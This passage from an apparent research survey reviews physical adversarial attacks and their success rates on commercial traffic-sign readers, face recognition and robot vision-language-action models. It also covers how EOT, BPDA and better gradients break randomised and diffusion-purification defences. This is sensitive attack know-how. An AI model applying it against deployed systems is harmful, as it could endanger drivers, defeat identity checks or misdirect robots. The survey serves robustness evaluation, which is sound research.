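The unlimited patch also had effects well beyond its own area. The detector missed 476 objects and reported 157 where there was only background, compared with about 300 and 10 when the screen was plain green. A patch designed to raise a detector's whole loss can therefore do more than add one false object, though this doesn't directly refute the prediction of Brown and colleagues, which concerned a patch aimed at a single class. Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to confident false detections that overwhelm less confident real ones.

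### Commercial sign readers

Carmakers don't publish the weights of their sign-recognition systems, so an attacker normally has to rely on transfer. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The attack used speed-limit signs altered without access to the target's weights, with random changes applied during optimisation to make them more robust. The signs reportedly fooled the car's system consistently in real driving. This shows that such attacks are possible, but not how many systems are vulnerable.

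*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale test of commercial systems. It covers published attacks that hide a real sign or make the system report a fake one. Some succeeded 100% of the time against particular functions of particular systems, but that success didn't carry over to other systems and functions. Overall success rates were much lower than expected from earlier research, which had mostly tested academic models.

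The study identifies "spatial memorization", a common design in commercial systems, as one potential major cause. Once a system with this design has recognised a sign, it can keep the sign registered even if its detections in later frames are wrong.

The way a car combines readings from different frames could determine whether an attack succeeds. Suppose, as a simplification, that an attack hides a stop sign in 85% of frames, the car records 20 frames on its approach, and errors in different frames are independent. If one correct reading is enough to register the sign, the attack has to succeed in all 20 frames, which has a probability of 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. Under the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed as protection, the same attack would almost always succeed.

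Memory could help an attacker who wants the car to register a sign that isn't there. A fake sign that works in only 10% of frames has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 if frames are independent. The 88% is not a forecast, because errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together and real systems may require several matching frames. But the example shows that a per-frame success rate is a poor guide to the result of a whole drive. The study therefore proposes new measures of success that take the memory into account, and uses them to reassess earlier attacks.

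### Simulation and real cameras in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks on other systems also tend to be less effective in the physical world than in digital tests, though the size of the drop varies widely. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attacked traffic-sign classifiers with a thin patterned ring around the sign's edge. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) used patterns painted on people's faces to defeat face recognition. *TRAP* used a printed tablecloth to redirect a robot arm.

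| Attack | Success on a computer | Success with a real camera |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, one sign classifier | 84.1% | 78.3% |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues, average of ten face-recognition models | 73.8% | 19.8% |
| *TRAP*, one robot model | 75.8% | 33.3% to 38.0% |

The drop for traffic signs is small partly because of how the researchers chose the figures. The 84.1% is the best result from 100 rounds of training. The 78.3% comes from a physical test of the examples that had transferred best between models, so it does not describe typical examples. The researchers printed these examples on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. Against three other classifiers, the same prints succeeded 43% to 52% of the time.

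All four classifiers recognised the clean prints under the same conditions, so the camera alone didn't cause the errors. The attack used EOT with four random views per step, varying rotation by up to 15 degrees, size by 10%, brightness by 20% and contrast by 10%. It succeeded less often as the camera moved farther away. Cropping restores a distant sign's size but not its lost detail, and none of the four random changes simulates that loss.

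The drop was largest for faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues restricted the attack to stripes and chevrons that a person could paint in five to ten minutes, and optimised their width, angle and colours by gradient descent. They then used an image generator to apply the patterns to photographs of faces. With the most effective pattern, the models' average accuracy was 26.2% on these images, but 80.2% when the pattern was painted on 20 volunteers.

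Even a random painted pattern lowered accuracy, to 88.0% on the generated images and 94.9% on real faces. Optimising the pattern lowered it by a further 62 points on the generated images but only 15 on real faces. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between models. On real faces, the best pattern cut one older model's accuracy to 48.7%, while the three transformer-based models stayed above 90%.

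The researchers photographed each person on a single day under good, steady lighting, which made the physical test hard for the attack. Several volunteers reported that Face ID wouldn't unlock their phones while they wore the paint. Phones may require a closer match than the experiment's models did, so the same pattern could be more effective against them.

*TRAP* attacks vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. The models it targets first produce an intermediate plan, such as a box around the object to pick up. The attack uses PGD to find a patch that makes the model generate the plan for a different task. A second loss term targets the movements. For example, the attack can make a robot pick up a knife when the user asks for a carrot.

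In simulation, the attack achieved its goal in 52.5% of trials on average across three models, and in 51.6% when the objects were in new positions. On a real robot, with the patch uncovered on the table, the attack changed at least one step of the plan in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the wrong task in only 5. With objects standing on the patch, the attack succeeded in 19 of 50 trials. A version of the patch optimised to look more natural succeeded in 17 of 50, a difference too small to show which version works better.

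The 95% confidence interval for 19 out of 50 runs from about 26% to 52%, well below the 75.8% that the same model showed in simulation. The tasks weren't the same, though, so the camera and printer may not account for the whole difference.

The robot attack also needs the model's weights. On a differently trained version of the same model, a patch's success rate in simulation fell from 48% to 18% for one model family and from 33% to 9% for another. A simple check that compares the plan with the user's instruction rejected 92.5% of attacks on the model used in the real-robot test, but it also rejected 13% of normal behaviour. An attacker who knew about the check could try to design a patch that passes it.

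Some attacks described as physical have only been tested digitally. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, used EOT to hide ships in radar images from a detector, lowering its AP50 from 97.9% to 37.2%. They propose producing the patch with a jamming signal, but their experiments only altered stored images.

These studies also don't show how much EOT contributes to physical success. The face-painting attack doesn't use it. Ji and colleagues' ablation tests the ring's width, and the main comparisons in *TRAP* test the movement loss, patch size and optimisation method. The clearest evidence for EOT still comes from digital tests such as Athalye and Sutskever's comparison with ordinary PGD. Measuring its effect on real objects would require printing matched patches optimised with and without it, as Xu and colleagues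 did for the straight-through estimate.

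## Attacking classifiers that randomise their input

Some defences randomly resize or crop every image, or add noise to it, before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may mislead the attacker, because the model will use a different draw when it classifies the finished image. These changes are similar to those a printer and camera make in a physical attack, but a white-box attacker can read their distribution from the defence's code instead of having to guess it. In their tests, Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know the distribution but not the particular draws that the model will use.

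EOT works against these classifiers without modification. At each PGD step, the attacker averages the gradients from K random draws of the defence's transformations to estimate the gradient of the average loss over all possible draws.

### Three defences from 2018

Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that resizes each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. The possible sizes and positions give 12,528 different patterns. They tested the defence with an attack on a small, fixed set of patterns and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the small attack had overfitted to its patterns. EOT avoids this by drawing new patterns at every step, so it never has to process all 12,528 at once.

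Chuan Guo and colleagues tested several input transformations, including cropping random pieces of the image, dropping random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly, and rebuilding the image from small patches of clean images. They thought it was crucial to hide the random choices from the attacker. The last two transformations also have no usable gradient, so Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with BPDA to attack them.

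Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), by Dhillon and colleagues, randomises the network instead of the image. It sets randomly chosen activations in each layer to zero and scales up the rest. Its designers tested it only with one-step attacks, which used the gradient from a single random draw.

The table includes the numbers of steps and draws from the attack programs, as Gao and colleagues describe them. The numbers for Guo's defence apply to the random-cropping version.

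| Defence | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | EOT attack, steps × draws | Accuracy under the EOT attack | Success of PGD with one draw per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie, resizing and padding | 32.8% | 1,000 × 30 | 0% | 100% in 200 steps |
| Guo, input transformations | over 60% | 1,000 × 30 | 0% | 99.0% in 1,000 steps |
| Dhillon, SAP | not given | 500 × 10 | 0% | 100% in 500 steps |

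Athalye and colleagues limited the perturbation to ε = 0.031 under ℓ∞ for Xie's and Dhillon's defences, and to a root-mean-square change of 0.05 for Guo's. For SAP, Dhillon's defence, they also had to stop the gradients from exploding because of division by numbers close to zero.

### When ordinary PGD is enough

The last column of the table comes from Gao and colleagues, who repeated the attacks with only one random draw per step. Xie's defence failed completely after 200 gradients per image, whereas the original attack used 30,000. As in their rotation test, the attack averaged over the randomness over successive steps.

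For example, suppose one pixel's gradient varies between draws according to a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. A single draw gives the right sign 69% of the time, so about 69 of 100 steps move the pixel in the right direction. The chance that most of the steps move it in the wrong direction is about 2 in 100,000.

This works only if the steps are small. With a step size of 2ε, every step takes the pixel to one of its limits, so the last draw alone decides where it ends, and that draw is wrong 31% of the time. Gao and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that PGD without EOT worked better with small steps, while PGD with EOT needed larger ones.

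More steps don't help if the gradient sign from a single draw is no better than chance, as in the four-pixel example. In Gao and colleagues' earlier test, EOT had an advantage under strong noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5. At 0.25, PGD without EOT did well if it ran for enough steps.

Some researchers advise evaluators to tune ordinary attacks before trying EOT. If an evaluator breaks a defence only with EOT, readers may assume that the defence would have resisted simpler attacks.

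### Wrong gradients and noisy gradients

Later defences used much more randomness. In 2019, Raff and colleagues published Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies a selection from 25 types of transformation in random order and at random strengths. They tested it against EOT combined with BPDA, as *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes, and reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences.

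That test was too weak because its gradients were wrong. To apply BPDA, BaRT's designers had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT on Imagenette and compared this method with other ways of getting a gradient. Every attack used EOT, 40 steps and ε = 16/255.

| Gradient used | Accuracy, nearly all of BaRT's transformations | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
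|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Mostly imitation networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Treat each transformation as if it did nothing | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradient wherever one exists | 25.24% | 26.06% |

Using the imitation networks worked worse than ignoring the transformations. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network can't reproduce a crop that moves part of a 224-pixel-wide image much farther than that. Using more draws wouldn't have solved this, because EOT reduces the noise in a gradient but doesn't correct a consistent error.

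Sitawarin and colleagues then built a defence from differentiable transformations, used an automatic search to tune it to be as strong as they could make it, and designed a new attack on it. The attack averages the logits before computing the loss, as described earlier. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, which bypass some of its layers, and averages several momentum terms with different decay factors.

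| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| Standard EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

On Imagenette, standard EOT made a weak defence look strong. Momentum and the new attack's other two changes both mattered, since the attack left 51% accuracy without momentum and 23% with momentum alone. Momentum reduces noise without extra computation because it reuses gradients from earlier draws. Standard EOT was less misleading on CIFAR-10, where the new attack was only four points better.

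AutoAttack did badly because its component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification. That saves time on a deterministic model, but a randomised model may classify the same input correctly on the next random draw. AutoAttack's special mode for randomised models did even worse, leaving 88.62% accuracy on Imagenette, almost the same as with no attack.

Sitawarin and colleagues also trained their defence on attacked images. This raised its robust accuracy to 41.30% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.68% on Imagenette. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which uses no randomness, reached 45.30% and 37.10% in the same comparison. The attack used in training took 50 steps, while the new attack needs more than a thousand to level off, so the training examples were probably too weak.

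### How to score an answer that varies

A randomised model can classify the same attacked image correctly on one draw and wrongly on the next, so the evaluator needs a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters for two hypothetical images, assuming the draws are independent and all wrong draws for an image give the same label.

| Rule for counting a success | Image that fools the model on 70% of draws | Image that fools the model on 10% of draws |
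|---|---|---|
| Wrong on one draw | 70% | 10% |
| Wrong by majority vote over 500 draws | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| Wrong at least once in 10 draws | almost 100% | 65% |
| Wrong on all 10 draws | 2.8% | almost 0% |

As an additional test, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong on all ten of ten runs. Xie's defence still had 0% accuracy. SAP's accuracy was below 10%, so it misclassified more than 90% of the images every time. Gao and colleagues instead used a majority vote over 500 random draws in their main experiments. Sitawarin and colleagues classified each finished adversarial image ten times and averaged the accuracy.

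A robust accuracy of 50% may mean that half the images always fool the model, or that every image fools it half the time. In the second case, an attacker who can resubmit an image will soon succeed with any of them. An image that fools the model on only 10% of random draws has a 96% chance of working at least once in 30 attempts, whereas a deterministic model would give the same answer every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) therefore argues that randomness can make a deployed model more vulnerable.

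The rule for counting an attack as successful should match how people will use the model. Counting any error as a success makes sense for a login system that allows repeated attempts, while a majority vote suits a model that votes before answering. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that the best attack also depends on the rule. An attacker who needs only one error should look for an image that sometimes fools the model, so the average that EOT maximises matters less.

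### What randomness does protect against

Randomness is more useful against attackers who can't compute gradients. These attackers send the model slightly different images and use the changes in its answers to decide how to alter the image next. If the answers also change at random, the attacker can't easily tell which changes the image caused. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* found that randomised defences were quite resistant to such attacks. Gao and colleagues agree that randomness helps when the attacker has few queries and doesn't know the transformations. But an attacker may be able to work out the transformations from the model's answers and then simulate them.

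Some randomised defences have also withstood tests with EOT. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) tested a network that switches between alternative paths, using ten draws per step because more draws didn't significantly strengthen the attack. It also ran attacks with the path held fixed, to check that the defence didn't depend on confusing the attacker. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD against its defence. Gradient attacks also did better than Square Attack and transferred attacks, whereas gradient masking usually produces the opposite result.

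These results are encouraging, but they don't show that randomness made the networks robust. If averaging over draws doesn't improve the attack, the randomness wasn't hindering it much, and the robustness may come from another part of the defence. *Randomness in ML Defenses* removed the randomness from three published defences and found that the deterministic versions withstood PGD about as well.

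Gao and colleagues argue that when random transformations make a classifier more robust, they also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. In their example, each input is a single number. One class has a normal distribution centred on −1 and the other on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model predicts the class from the number's sign, and the attacker can move the number by up to 1. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

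| Model | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Share of all inputs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Decision boundary adjusted for the added number | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness with the third column, which improves when the defence adds noise and falls back as the model regains its accuracy. The last column, the product of the two before it, is robust accuracy as this report defines it, and the defence never improves it. The third column improves only because the model misclassifies more of the unattacked inputs.

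Their experiments on real images show a similar trade-off. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to CIFAR-10 images, targeted attacks never succeeded against a network that hadn't trained on noisy images, but its clean accuracy was only 12.3%, barely better than guessing. A network trained on noisy images had a clean accuracy of 71.1%, and the attack succeeded against it 18.1% of the time.

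That is still a low success rate for an attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step, although an untargeted attack would succeed more often. Adding noise can also be useful without confusing an attacker. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, which can support a mathematical guarantee that no sufficiently small change will alter the answer. Gao and colleagues exempt this use from their criticism.

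### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion purification tries to get the benefit of noise without the loss of accuracy. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise gradually. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. It works as follows:

1. Scale the image down slightly and add random noise, which gives √(1 − v) x + √v η. Here v is the noise variance and η is standard normal noise.
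2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) often uses a noise variance v of about 0.10. For pixel values between −1 and 1, this gives a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the size of an 8/255 perturbation rescaled to the same range. The noise obscures the perturbation, and the diffusion model reconstructs a plausible clean image. The perturbation survives if there is too little noise, but too much noise erases the image's content.

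The attacker has to backpropagate through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results can take more memory than a graphics card has. When Gao and colleagues tried to evaluate DiffPure in 2022, they needed several hours to attack eight CIFAR-10 images. They suspected that the original evaluation, which used 100 PGD steps and 20 to 30 draws, was too weak.

DiffPure's designers had saved memory with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate results with a numerical solver instead of storing them. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the solver's accuracy. Lee and Kim instead attacked a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. They then tested the attacked images on the full defence. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first figure is the original,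 as *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports it, and the others are Lee and Kim's at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, original evaluation | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| BPDA | Approximation on the backward pass | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | Surrogate | 46.84% |

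Changing only the gradient in the PGD attack lowered accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. Both versions used EOT, so the weaker attack failed mainly because its gradient was inaccurate, as with BaRT. Lee and Kim used 200 steps with 20 random draws per step, or 4,000 gradients per image.

Better gradients lowered accuracy even more for GDMP, a related defence that guides the purified image towards the original input. Its accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim also tested GDMP with a different similarity measure for the guidance and with no guidance. All three versions scored between 74% and 76% under BPDA, but under PGD with EOT, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance and 6.88% with the other measure. The guidance probably helps preserve the perturbation, since it pulls the purified image towards the attacked one.

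DiffPure still offers protection, since an undefended classifier of the same kind has almost no accuracy under PGD. It also requires no retraining of the classifier. But an adversarially trained network of the same size kept 63.38% accuracy under AutoAttack in Lee and Kim's comparison, well above DiffPure's 46.84%. Combining the two defences didn't help. One adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 52.97% when strong purification was added.

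Lee and Kim's own purification method, which repeats the process eight times with increasing noise, reached 55.82% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, it reached 42.15%, against 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. The ImageNet result is less certain because the attack used only 20 steps instead of 200.

Later work has supported the lower estimates for DiffPure. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient with checkpointing, which stores some intermediate results and recomputes the rest, and combined it with many PGD steps and EOT draws. Robust accuracy was between 41% and 46%, depending on the denoising method and the number of steps.

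An attacker may not need the full gradient for a transferred attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) computes attacks through a shortened denoiser and tests them on other defences, including DiffPure. The attack was too weak with a single denoising step, but using more than three steps brought little further improvement.
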